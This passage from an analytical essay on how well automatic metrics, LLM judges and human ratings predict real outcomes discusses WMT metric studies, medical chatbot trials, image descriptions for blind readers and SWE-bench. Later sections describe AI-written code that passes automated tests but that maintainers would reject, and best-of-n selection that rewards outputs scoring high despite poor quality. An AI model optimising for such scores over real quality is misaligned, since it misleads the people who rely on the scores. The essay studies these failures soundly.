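The same effect seems to appear in more recent data. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared 25 to 35 metrics with human ratings on each of six datasets from the 2022 to 2024 rounds of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. One metric, PrismSrc, scores translations without a reference. Its system-level Pearson correlation with the ratings of 15 English–Chinese systems was 0.931. The arcsine formula would convert that to 88% of pairs in the right order, but the metric's Kendall correlation was 0.105, which corresponds to about 55%. One or two outlying systems would explain the discrepancy. On Japanese–English, the same metric had a Pearson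 correlation of −0.773.

Pooling different kinds of material can also inflate a correlation. For example, raters might give three translations of an easy sentence 80, 85 and 90 points, and three translations of a hard one 40, 45 and 50. A metric might score the easy sentence's translations 90, 85 and 80, and the hard one's 50, 45 and 40. The correlation is 0.92 across all six translations but −1 within each sentence, so an editor who used the metric to choose between two translations of the same sentence would always pick the one raters scored lower.

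A milder version of this occurs in practice. For Google's MetricX-24 on Czech–Ukrainian, Gao and colleagues report a correlation with human ratings of 0.576 when they pool the outputs of 11 systems, but an average of only 0.264 among different systems' translations of the same sentence. By the arcsine formula, the chance of a correct choice falls from about 70% to under 60%. Part of the pooled correlation probably comes from the metric distinguishing easy sentences from hard ones, which does not help an editor choose between translations of a particular sentence.

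It also matters whether the correlation is calculated across individual sentences or across systems' average scores. Suppose system A's translations all deserve 52 points and system B's all deserve 50, and a metric's score for each translation has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. On a single sentence, A gets the higher score only 56% of the time. Over 1,000 sentences, the errors mostly cancel, and A's average is almost certain to be higher.

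The metric mre-score had three very different correlations on the English–Chinese data:

- 0.989 for the average scores of the 15 systems
- 0.487 among different systems' translations of the same sentence
- 0.105 among one system's translations of different sentences

A city could reasonably use this metric to shortlist translation systems. After buying one, it might want to send the worst tenth of the system's translated fire warnings to a human translator. Using the metric to find them would be little better than picking warnings at random.

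System-level correlations above 0.9 are common in these six datasets, but no metric exceeded 0.64 on single outputs, even with all six datasets pooled.

### Choosing between two systems

Buyers and developers usually want to know which of two systems is better. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) therefore counted how often metrics and human raters preferred the same system, instead of correlating their scores. It also avoided correlation because the typical size of a score difference in COMET and some other learned metrics varied between language pairs, so a correlation across all pairs would have mixed incompatible scales.

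The data consist of 2.3 million ratings of 4,380 translation systems, collected in Microsoft's own evaluations between mid-2018 and early 2021. Paid bilingual raters compared each translation with its source and scored it from 0 to 100, without seeing a reference translation. In a typical evaluation, two to four systems translated the same set of about 500 sentences.

Across 3,344 pairs of systems, COMET agreed with the raters on 83.4% and BLEU on 74.6%. When Kocmi and colleagues kept only the 1,717 pairs for which a statistical test found a real difference in the ratings, at the usual 5% threshold, agreement rose to 96.5% for COMET and 88.2% for BLEU. At a stricter threshold of 0.1%, which left 1,176 pairs, agreement was 99.2% for COMET and 94.6% for BLEU.

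These totals imply that on the 1,627 pairs without a clear difference, COMET agreed with the raters about 70% of the time and BLEU about 60%. Some of the disagreements come from error in the human ratings, because when two systems are close, the raters' average over 500 sentences may put them in the wrong order.

Agreement also depended on the kind of text. For 78 pairs of clearly different systems tested on parliamentary discussions, COMET still agreed with the raters on 93.6%, but BLEU agreed on only 61.5%. A developer who relied on BLEU for these pairs would have chosen the worse system more than a third of the time. Kocmi and colleagues concluded that relying on BLEU alone had held back better models and led to bad deployment decisions. They recommended COMET as the main metric, with a significance test on the scores.

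The systems and metrics in this study are now several generations old, so its percentages don't describe current ones. Even with newer metrics, a significance test can rule out the choice of test sentences as the cause of a score difference, but it can't rule out that the metric is biased towards one of the systems.

Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, tested for such favouritism in XCOMET, the metric that agreed best with human ratings in the 2023 WMT competition. They used 15 Chinese–English systems. Professional raters had scored 1,177 segments per system with MQM, which counts penalty points as negative numbers. The researchers fitted a curve for each system that gives the average human rating for each XCOMET score, and one curve for all the systems together.

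The same XCOMET score went with different human ratings for different systems. A score of 0.7 corresponded to an average rating of −5.2 for Lan-BridgeMT, the system that raters liked best, and −10.2, about twice as many penalty points, for NLLB-Greedy, the one they liked least.

To measure the effect on a whole system, von Däniken and colleagues used the common curve to convert the system's XCOMET scores into predicted ratings, then subtracted its average human rating from the average prediction. The difference was −0.82 for Lan-BridgeMT, which XCOMET underrated, and +2.00 for NLLB-Greedy, which it overrated. The two systems were 4.47 points apart in human ratings but only 1.66 points apart in predicted ratings. Ranking by predicted ratings moved NLLB-Greedy up from 15th place to 12th and put a system based on GPT-4 in first place instead of Lan-BridgeMT.

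More test sentences would not help, because these errors are systematic and do not cancel out. In Messick's terms, they are construct-irrelevant variance, since the score depends partly on which system wrote the text. XCOMET's segment-level correlation with the ratings was 0.65, which is high for the field, but it did not reveal the problem. The risk is probably greatest for a new kind of system, because a metric's record of agreement with human ratings comes entirely from older systems.

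### What disagreement between raters can hide

When human raters disagree a lot, an LLM judge can very easily agree with them more than they agree with each other. The LLM judge of translations into Khmer and other languages looked good partly because of this comparison.

*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Five people had labelled each pair according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The LLM judge, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, labelled each pair 20 times, and its most frequent label counted as its answer. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

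| Sentence pairs | People with each other | Judge with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

In the top row, the judge looks as good as a person. In the other rows, it does better than people only where people disagree, and worse where the answer is clear. The two columns measure slightly different things, because each person is compared with other people's individual labels, while the judge is compared with the majority label, which is more stable. When raters split, their agreement drops sharply, and almost anything can look good by comparison. In a simulation by Elangovan and colleagues, even random labels seemed to match the human standard when enough items were contested.

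The gap in the second row also needs care, because Elangovan and colleagues selected pairs on which people agreed perfectly, so any judge that makes mistakes must fall short. The judge's error rate on these clear cases is more informative. It gave a different label from all five people on 11% of them, and on 20% of such pairs in a similar collection called SNLI. Claude 3 Sonnet is far behind current models, which may make fewer such errors, but a single overall figure can hide these errors for any judge.

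Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for clear and contested items. For matters of taste, where raters can reasonably differ, they also suggest grouping outputs by their median human rating and comparing the spread of human and machine ratings within each group. When they did this for the coherence of the SummEval summaries, they found that one judge, Mistral Large 2, never gave a 1 and almost never gave a 5. The median human rating was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. A publisher who released only the summaries this judge rated 5 would release almost nothing, even though the judge's Spearman correlation with the median human rating was a respectable 0.56.

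They also compared win rates, the share of contests that one model wins against another, which are often used to choose between models. People judged 38 pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the majority preferred GPT-4's answer in 53% of them. GPT-4's answers won 74% of the pairs when GPT-4 was the judge and 45% when Claude 3 Sonnet was. Claude's figure was closer to the human one because its errors happened to cancel out more, even though it matched the human majority on only 50% of individual pairs, compared with 61% for GPT-4. With 38 pairs, this could be luck, but it illustrates why good agreement on single answers does not guarantee a good estimate of which model people prefer.

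Many researchers do not check their LLM judges against people. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used several language models to extract information from 14,171 papers published at four major conferences between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 3,334 on text generation. In 2025, more papers used LLM judges than human evaluation, but fewer than 8% of papers validated the judges against people. They also found that LLM judges tracked overall quality but agreed poorly with people on narrower criteria such as fluency.

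A metric that others have validated on one task may not be valid for another. Ni'mah, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *NLG Evaluation Metrics Beyond Correlation Analysis*, tested UniEval, a learned metric, on three kinds of text. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.341 for summaries, 0.298 for conversational replies and 0.006 for texts that had to keep to a given topic or sentiment. A team that adopted UniEval for this last task because of its results on summaries would have based its decisions on scores almost uncorrelated with human ratings.

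### Correcting a metric with a small sample of ratings

An organisation that can afford some human ratings, but not enough to answer its question, can combine them with an automated metric. In prediction-powered evaluation, it scores a large number of outputs automatically and has people rate a small random sample of them. It uses the sample to estimate how far the metric is off on average, then corrects the large set of scores accordingly. The underlying statistical method dates from 2023, and Gao and colleagues adapted it to comparing two systems.

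Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the human ratings of the two systems' outputs for the same input, and F₁ and F₂ the metric's scores. People rate the outputs for L inputs, while another U inputs have only metric scores. The estimated difference between the systems is

δ̂ = (λ/U) Σ_unrated (F₁ − F₂) + (1/L) Σ_rated [(Y₁ − Y₂) − λ(F₁ − F₂)].

The first term is the metric's score on the unrated inputs. The second term, the correction, is the average difference between the ratings and the metric's scores on the rated inputs. λ is the weight given to the metric, so when λ = 0, only the ratings count.

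Suppose a city compares translation systems A and B on 900 notices, and bilingual raters judge both translations of 100 of them. On the 800 unrated notices, A leads by 6 points on the metric. On the 100 rated notices, A leads by 5 points on the metric but by only 1 point in the raters' judgments. With λ = 1, the estimate is 6 + (1 − 5) = 2 points. The metric's lead for A was 4 points too large on the rated notices, so the city subtracts 4 points from its lead on the unrated ones. With λ = 0.5, both of the metric's leads are halved, and the estimate is 3 + (1 − 2.5) = 1.5 points.

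For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many random samples. The metric's average output is added once and subtracted once, so its bias cancels and only the average difference in ratings remains. Scores and ratings don't need to use the same scale.

The best λ makes the estimate vary least from sample to sample. It equals the covariance between the rating differences and the score differences, divided by (1 + L/U) times the variance of the score differences. If the metric contains no useful information, the covariance is zero, so λ is zero and the city relies only on its raters. A metric that tends to score the worse translation higher can still help, because λ becomes negative.

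Gao and colleagues tested the method on the WMT data by repeatedly drawing small samples and comparing the estimates with the ratings of the full datasets. When they used an LLM judge called GEMBA on its own, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. The intervals were narrow because they were based on thousands of scores, but they were centered on the wrong value. With the correction, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals based on ratings alone.

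The method also gives a new way to compare metrics, by how many human ratings they save. Let r be the correlation between the rating differences and the score differences for two systems on the same inputs. The metric can predict a share r² of the variance in the rating differences, so if there are many more unrated inputs than rated ones, the city can reduce the number of ratings by a share of about r² and keep the same precision. A correlation of 0.4 saves about 16% of the ratings, and a correlation of 0.71 saves about half.

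Gao and colleagues averaged r² over all pairs of systems in each dataset. The best metric reduced the number of ratings needed by 18.6% for English–Chinese, 15.5% for English–German and 9.3% for Chinese–English. BLEU never reduced it by more than 4.3%. With the best metric, a comparison that would otherwise need 1,000 rated inputs still needs about 810 to 910, a modest saving given that many researchers use these metrics to replace raters entirely.

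The savings are small partly because the method relies on the difference in ratings between two translations of the same sentence, and metrics predict that difference less well than they predict the ratings themselves. A high system-level correlation is a poor guide to the savings. On Japanese–English, XLsim had the highest system-level Pearson correlation of 35 metrics (0.987) but ranked 19th in savings (5.6%).

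The tests also suggest that raters should judge both systems on the same inputs. In ratings-only comparisons, using different inputs for each system increased the variance by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset. The standard significance test can be unreliable with very small samples. In simulations with 20 rated inputs and no real difference between the systems, it wrongly favoured one system in up to 12% of trials, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the rating differences many times to see what chance alone would produce, stayed close to 5%.

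Prediction-powered evaluation removes much of the risk in the earlier examples. If a metric is biased towards one system, as XCOMET was towards NLLB-Greedy, the human ratings on a sample are used to correct that bias on average. However, the sample must resemble the rest of the texts. If the city's raters see only routine notices, the city won't learn how accurate the metric is on fire warnings. The correction also applies to the average difference between systems, so an editor cannot use it to decide whether a particular warning is safe to publish.

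The method also can't correct the raters' errors, because it estimates how they would rate all the outputs and treats those ratings as the truth. Suppose the raters prefer system A because its warnings read more smoothly, but residents leave the building sooner when they receive system B's blunter warnings. The corrected estimate will be higher for A, and collecting 10,000 ratings instead of 100 would only make the city more confident in the wrong choice.

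## Whether human ratings predict what happens to users

Suppose the city tests its fire warnings on residents as well as raters. Its metric has a correlation of 0.8 with the raters' scores, and those scores have a correlation of 0.5 with how quickly residents leave the building. The metric's correlation with residents' speed could then be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92, so an official who multiplies the two correlations to get 0.4 could be far off.

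If a is the metric's correlation with ratings and b is the ratings' correlation with outcomes, the metric's correlation with outcomes lies somewhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

The reason is easier to see if each set of numbers is drawn as an arrow, with the correlation between two sets equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37°, and 0.5 to 60°. The angle between the metric and the outcomes can then be as small as 23° (a correlation of 0.92) if their arrows lie on the same side of the ratings arrow, or as large as 97° (a correlation of −0.12) if they lie on opposite sides.

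Suppose a metric has a positive correlation a with human ratings, and the ratings have a positive correlation b with outcomes. The metric is certain to correlate positively with outcomes only if a² + b² is greater than 1. If the metric correlates with ratings at 0.8, the ratings must correlate with outcomes at more than 0.6. To guarantee a correlation of at least 0.5 between the metric and outcomes, the ratings would have to correlate with outcomes at 0.92.

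The metric's true correlation with outcomes also depends on what the raters miss. The ratings explain part of the metric's score and part of the outcomes, leaving a remainder in each. In the city's case, the metric's correlation with outcomes is 0.4 + 0.52ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two remainders. Multiplying the correlations gives the right answer only if ρ is zero. Suppose the metric favors long, polished sentences more than the raters do, while residents act faster on short ones. If ρ is −0.5, the metric's correlation with outcomes falls to 0.14. By the arcsine formula, the metric would then score the more effective of two random warnings higher only 54% of the time. Multiplying can also give too low a value. If naming the street raises a warning's score, and raters overlook this detail but residents need it, the metric could predict outcomes better than the raters do.

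### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements a trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about. A trial might measure blood pressure, for example, because waiting to see who has a stroke would take years.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. A large trial then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but the patients who took them died at more than twice the rate of those on the placebo.

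The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a stricter test for surrogates in 1989. A valid surrogate must be related to the outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on it. Among patients with the same surrogate value, knowing who received the treatment should not help to predict who dies. In 1996, Thomas Fleming and David DeMets reviewed a series of surrogate failures and described several ways that a surrogate can mislead. It may be a symptom that plays no part in causing death. The treatment may act on only one of several causes. Or the treatment may cause harm that the surrogate doesn't reflect, as the heart drugs did.

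For the city, Prentice's condition would mean that among warnings rated 80, residents leave equally quickly whichever system wrote the warning. Von Däniken and colleagues tested a similar condition for automated scores and human ratings, and found that the same XCOMET score corresponded to very different human ratings for different systems. Prentice's condition is demanding, and a surrogate can be useful without meeting it. But evidence for a surrogate from one class of drugs may not apply to another. Likewise, ratings that reliably separate two versions of a translation system may be a poor guide to whether the city should replace its written warnings with a chatbot.

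### How raters differ from users

Researchers who study search engines classify raters by how close they are to real users. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, define a gold assessor as someone who knows the subject and had the need behind the search. A silver assessor knows the subject but didn't have the need, and a bronze assessor has neither the knowledge nor the need. For example, a pharmacist who looks up a dose for a customer is gold, another pharmacist paid to rate the same search results is silver, and a crowd worker who rates them is bronze.

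By this standard, the professional translators who rate systems for WMT are silver, and SummEval's crowd workers are bronze. Such raters guess what would satisfy a need they don't have. They also have no stake in the result, so overlooking a wrong dose doesn't affect them. They usually judge a single output, while a user can ask a follow-up question, compare several answers or give up. Raters often have a reference or the source text, which helps them catch errors that a user would act on. But it can also make them too lenient, because someone who already knows what a garbled sentence should mean may not notice how confusing it is.

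Gold assessments are expensive. Thomas and colleagues cite a case in which six contractors worked for two to four weeks on one part of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. A typical part has only a few tens of judged queries. Gold assessors are also inconsistent. In one study, judges gave two nearly identical documents the same rating for the same search need only 76% to 85% of the time. Gold ratings also don't directly measure outcomes, since people can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

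Ratings can also mislead when raters' tasks differ from users' needs, as happened in the early rounds of TREC's Web Track. Hyperlinks between pages are extremely helpful for ranking web search results, but several teams that tried using them in the track concluded that they were at best no help and probably made results worse. A search company that trusted those results would have discarded one of its best sources of information. According to Thomas and colleagues, the track's tasks and relevance criteria didn't reflect how people use the web. For example, many links containing a company's name are good evidence of which page is the company's own site, but weaker evidence of which page best discusses a topic.

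Even when the task is right, a large difference in a metric may matter little to users. For each relevant result, a standard search metric called mean average precision (MAP) calculates the share of results down to that point that are relevant, then averages these shares. If the only two relevant pages for a query are in first and third place, the query scores (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83, but if they are in second and third place, it scores (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58. Despite this big drop, someone who needs just one good page only has to skip one bad result.

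In a 2006 experiment, Andrew Turpin and Falk Scholer tested whether mean average precision (MAP) predicts how well people search. They gave people search engines with MAP fixed at levels between 55% and 95%. People using engines with higher MAP did not find a relevant page any faster, and MAP was at most weakly related to how many relevant pages they found in five minutes.

### When users supply the question

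A chatbot's performance depends on its users, who decide what to tell it and which parts of its answer to believe. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in an experiment with 1,298 people in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and revised them until they agreed on the right response, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might explain each case. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or to join a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants chose a response and named the conditions they thought relevant. Each group gave 600 answers.

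When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time, on average. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing a response, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

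| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions listed per participant answer (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

The table shows two problems. First, models mentioned a relevant condition much less often in conversation than when they had the full scenario, partly because participants left out details. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that the first message was incomplete in 16. In nine of those 16, the participant never mentioned further symptoms. Second, participants left much of the correct advice they received out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 39%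 were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

The order of the models also changes from row to row. Llama 3 scored highest when tested alone, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, and GPT-4o's users listed the most relevant conditions. The margins of error overlap in the lower two rows, so the order there is uncertain. But a health service that picked Llama 3 for its 99.2% score would have had no evidence that patients would do better with it.

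The health service would not have learned of the problem from either of two cheaper tests. One was MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, from which Bean and colleagues selected 236 about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario.

The other test replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They were also too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right response or none did. When simulated patients did 10 percentage points better on a scenario, real people chose the right response only about 2 to 3 points more often and named relevant conditions no more often. A developer who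 used simulated patients to find the scenarios that confuse real ones would often have picked the wrong scenarios.

The experiment is limited evidence about ratings because nobody rated the models' replies. It compares outcomes with tests of correctness, not with raters' opinions. The models also date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. A model that asked better questions could get users to mention many of the missing symptoms, but only a test with people could show whether it does. The participants weren't ill, so their own health didn't depend on the answer. Reiter cites the experiment as a good example of measuring real-world impact, but would ideally base such tests on real patients asking about their own health.

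Users may also receive different answers from the ones raters saw. Evaluators usually send each question to a model with no memory of earlier conversations, while many chatbots adapt to what they know about the user. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and return the answers, and also sent the prompts directly to the underlying models. The models suggested Tesla 93% of the time when asked directly to recommend companies, but 35% in users' accounts. On one medical multiple-choice question, users' accounts produced all four possible answers.

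More varied recommendations may be better ones, and Wang and colleagues did not measure what users did with them, so these differences do not show that the chatbots served users worse. They also chose benchmark questions on which the models' answers already varied, so the results do not show how often personalisation changes an answer to an ordinary question. The results do show that raters can judge a direct answer well even though many users never see that answer.

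### Descriptions for blind readers

Image descriptions are a useful test of ratings because their intended users are blind and the usual raters are sighted. Blind people browse the web with screen readers, which read the descriptions aloud. Developers often score automatic descriptions with CLIPScore, a metric that converts the image and the text into vectors and measures how similar they are. Earlier studies found that metrics of this type agree well with sighted people's ratings when the images are shown on their own.

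Outside such studies, images appear in a context. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a park with a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture in front. A detailed description of the gazebo's roof is useful in an encyclopedia article about gazebos but useless in one about sculpture. CLIPScore gives the description the same score in both cases because the article is not part of its input.

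The researchers placed 18 images in 17 Wikipedia articles and had 16 blind or low-vision people and 59 sighted people rate the descriptions in context. For the 68 descriptions that both groups rated, CLIPScore's correlation with the blind and low-vision group's ratings of overall quality was 0.075. For the sighted group, it was −0.013 before they saw the image and 0.139 afterwards. None of these correlations differs significantly from zero. With so few descriptions, a weak correlation is still possible, but the data rule out a strong one.

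Ratings from sighted people and from blind and low-vision people were significantly correlated on every question, and CLIPScore failed with both groups. So the main problem was probably the missing context, rather than sighted people not knowing what blind people need. A developer could have discovered it by showing sighted raters the article. Sighted raters were not perfect substitutes, though. Only the blind and low-vision group tended to prefer longer descriptions, and popular guidelines recommend short ones.

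That preference also made another metric, SPURTS, look better than it was. SPURTS scores the text without using the image, so it cannot detect when a description belongs to the wrong picture. Its scores still correlated significantly with the blind and low-vision group's overall ratings, mostly because both rose with description length. Length alone explained 15.2% of the variation in those ratings, and adding SPURTS raised this only to 16.6%. CLIPScore can detect mismatched descriptions, since its average fell from 0.73 to 0.43 when Kreiss and colleagues shuffled the descriptions among the images. It is therefore a reasonable check on whether a description matches its image, even though it is a poor measure of whether the description is useful.

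When the researchers changed CLIPScore to take the article into account, its correlation with the blind and low-vision group's ratings rose to 0.201. At that correlation, the higher-rated of two random descriptions would still get the higher score only about 56% of the time.

Later work confirms that context matters to people who use image descriptions. *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel, 2024) presents a browser extension that gives a language model the relevant parts of the web page along with the image. On a furniture shop's page, the extension describes the sofa's chenille fabric, while a description based on the image alone covers the whole room and calls the fabric velvet-like. Twelve blind or low-vision people rated the context-aware descriptions significantly higher for quality, relevance and plausibility, and all of them wanted to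 use the system in future.

Some participants also saw a danger that readers may trust specific details more than they should. A blind reader is the best judge of whether a description is useful but usually can't check whether it is true. Even gold ratings can therefore rise when a system becomes more convincing without becoming more accurate. In *CANVAS*, Nagarajan (2026) cites research in which blind users tended to trust fluent captions and fill in missing details themselves. When Nagarajan had three language models describe 50 artworks, at most 10% of any model's descriptions signalled uncertainty. Sighted raters are better placed to judge accuracy because they can see the image, so a sound evaluation needs both groups.

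Using language models as judges has not clearly solved the problem. Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, argue that existing judges still miss the particular requirements of blind users who need help with navigation. They studied the preferences of blind and low-vision participants and used them to create a large dataset of simulated preferences for building better judges. Simulated patients predicted real ones badly, so anyone who builds a judge on this data should check it against real users before relying on it. It would also help to measure outcomes directly, such as whether a pedestrian finds the entrance or a shopper orders the right sofa.

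### Code that passes its tests

A computer can check code by running it, which seems to avoid the need for fallible human raters. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI agent proposes a code change to solve each problem, and an automated grader runs a set of tests on it. A project's maintainers decide whether to merge a change into the main version, and they have to deal with its consequences.

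METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

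The maintainers approved only 68% of those human-written changes, so their judgement was either inconsistent or stricter than before. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after adjustment, the automated grader's scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers', and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

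The effect on estimates of AI ability can be large. METR also measures ability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a forum post about the study, this length falls from 50 minutes to 8 when success requires the maintainers' approval instead of passing the tests. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) also concluded that automated scoring overestimates what agents can do. In that work, an agent passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of a small set of harder problems.

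Most of the grader's mistakes were passing bad changes. Maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one problem. The sample is small, but it suggests that a project could safely use the tests to discard bad changes. It should not merge a change just because it passes.

The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit on the models' ability. The comparison also favors the agents in one way, because the maintainers ignored that the changes lacked proper tests of their own.

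Agents have also improved a great deal since the study, whose newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from evaluations of public models that abilities relevant to AI research and development are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. The share of changes that maintainers would accept has probably risen too. A project can have its own maintainers review a sample to find out how much, which takes far less work than fixing the bad code merged over several months.

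### When ratings and controlled tests are enough

Ratings often predict what users think. In their review of search evaluation, Thomas and colleagues report that standard metrics generally correlated well with the assessments of participants in laboratory searches. In one study, metrics correlated moderately with how satisfied searchers said they were at the end. Other studies found that metrics were valid but too insensitive to detect small differences, or not valid at all, depending on the outcome and the setting.

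These results are compatible with Turpin and Scholer's. Satisfaction is a judgement of the results, so it should be more closely related to a rater's judgement than task time is. A determined searcher can make up for a poor ranking by reading faster or further, which weakens the link between ratings and task time. Ratings are therefore good evidence when the user's opinion is the outcome that matters and the user can tell a good result from a bad one. Users can usually tell when they are choosing a film to watch, but often not when they are deciding whether a headache needs an ambulance.

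An LLM judge can also predict users' judgements better than human raters do. In earlier work by Thomas and colleagues, a language model agreed with gold assessors more often than third-party human raters did. A developer who tested the model only against those raters would have counted some of its correct answers as mistakes. Disagreement between a metric and human raters is evidence against the metric only if the raters predict users' judgements better than the metric does.

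Field data can also mislead. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, the results of experiments on live users differed by 20% depending on whether analysts averaged over interactions, sessions or people. A metric may agree with clicks only because both depend on search terms in the page's title, regardless of the page's quality. When a company changes its model, interface and prices in the same month, a rise in customer satisfaction doesn't show which change caused it.

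Controlled tests avoid this by changing one thing at a time. Thomas and colleagues recommend making a system slightly worse, for example by removing sources from its answers or adding irrelevant documents to its search results, and checking whether the metric falls. Because the researchers control the size of the damage, they can also learn how sensitive the metric is. A metric that doesn't change when half the sources are removed should not be used to choose between two systems that differ in how well they cite sources. The method works only if the damaged version is definitely worse for users. If an evaluator removes a paragraph that readers would have skipped anyway, the score may be right not to fall, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the metric is faulty.

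A controlled experiment can include users. The one by Bean and colleagues was less realistic than a clinic but much more informative than an exam score. They could trace where information was lost because they wrote the scenarios and knew the right answers. In records of real patients' conversations, nobody would know which symptoms a patient had failed to mention. They also randomly assigned people to different tools, so they could attribute differences in results to the tools.

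The right test depends on what affects the outcome besides the AI's output. Ratings may be enough when people read a text as it stands and little else affects the result, as when someone skims a summary to decide whether to open an article. A controlled test with users is worth running when they have to supply information, combine the output with other material or decide how far to trust it. Field data are needed to estimate how large an effect will be in ordinary use, with people who are tired, hurried or frightened.

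The city could run a small test of this kind by measuring how quickly volunteers respond to 100 translated warnings in a drill. Suppose the metric has a correlation of 0.3 with their speed. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.47. Even if the city knew the correlations of 0.8 and 0.5 exactly, it could only conclude that the metric's correlation with speed lies between −0.12 and 0.92. The city would therefore learn more about its metric from 100 measured outcomes than from any number of additional ratings.

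## How selecting and training on a score changes what it means

Suppose the city's drill shows that the metric predicts how quickly volunteers respond. The supplier then starts generating 100 translations of each warning and sending only the one with the highest score. The translations in the drill weren't selected this way. Features that earn undeservedly high scores will be more common in the selected translations than they were in the drill, so the correlation from the drill no longer applies to what residents read.

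### Picking the highest score

Suppose the true quality of translations has a standard deviation of 6 points, and the metric's score equals the true quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 8 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of 10 points, because 6² + 8² = 10², and their correlation with quality is 6/10, or 0.6. If quality and error both follow bell curves, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates scores about 25 points, or 2.5 standard deviations, above average. Its true quality is only 9 points above average, or 1.5 standard deviations of quality, and the other 16 points are error.

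Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If the errors average zero, the expected true quality of an output with score s is

average quality + (s − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

In the example, the fraction is 36/100, and 0.36 × 25 = 9. In standard deviations, the rule is to multiply by the correlation, which gives 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5.

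Despite this shrinkage, the selected translation is still better than a random one, and a larger pool helps further, since the best of 1,000 would be nearly 12 points above average in quality. But a supplier who reports a 25-point improvement overstates the gain in quality by 16 points. Running the metric again won't reveal this, because it makes the same errors on the same texts. The metric also becomes less useful for choosing among the top-scoring translations. In the top tenth by score, its correlation with quality falls from 0.6 to about 0.29, because the scores are similar while quality still varies a lot.

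Selecting for high scores lowers quality only if some outputs score high despite being poor. For example, one candidate in 1,000 might be garbled text that the metric scores 50 points above average, although its true quality is 30 points below average.

| Candidates | Chance of garbled text in the pool | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | +16 | +5.2 |
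| 30 | 3% | +21 | +6.2 |
| 100 | 10% | +27 | +5.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | +44 | −15 |

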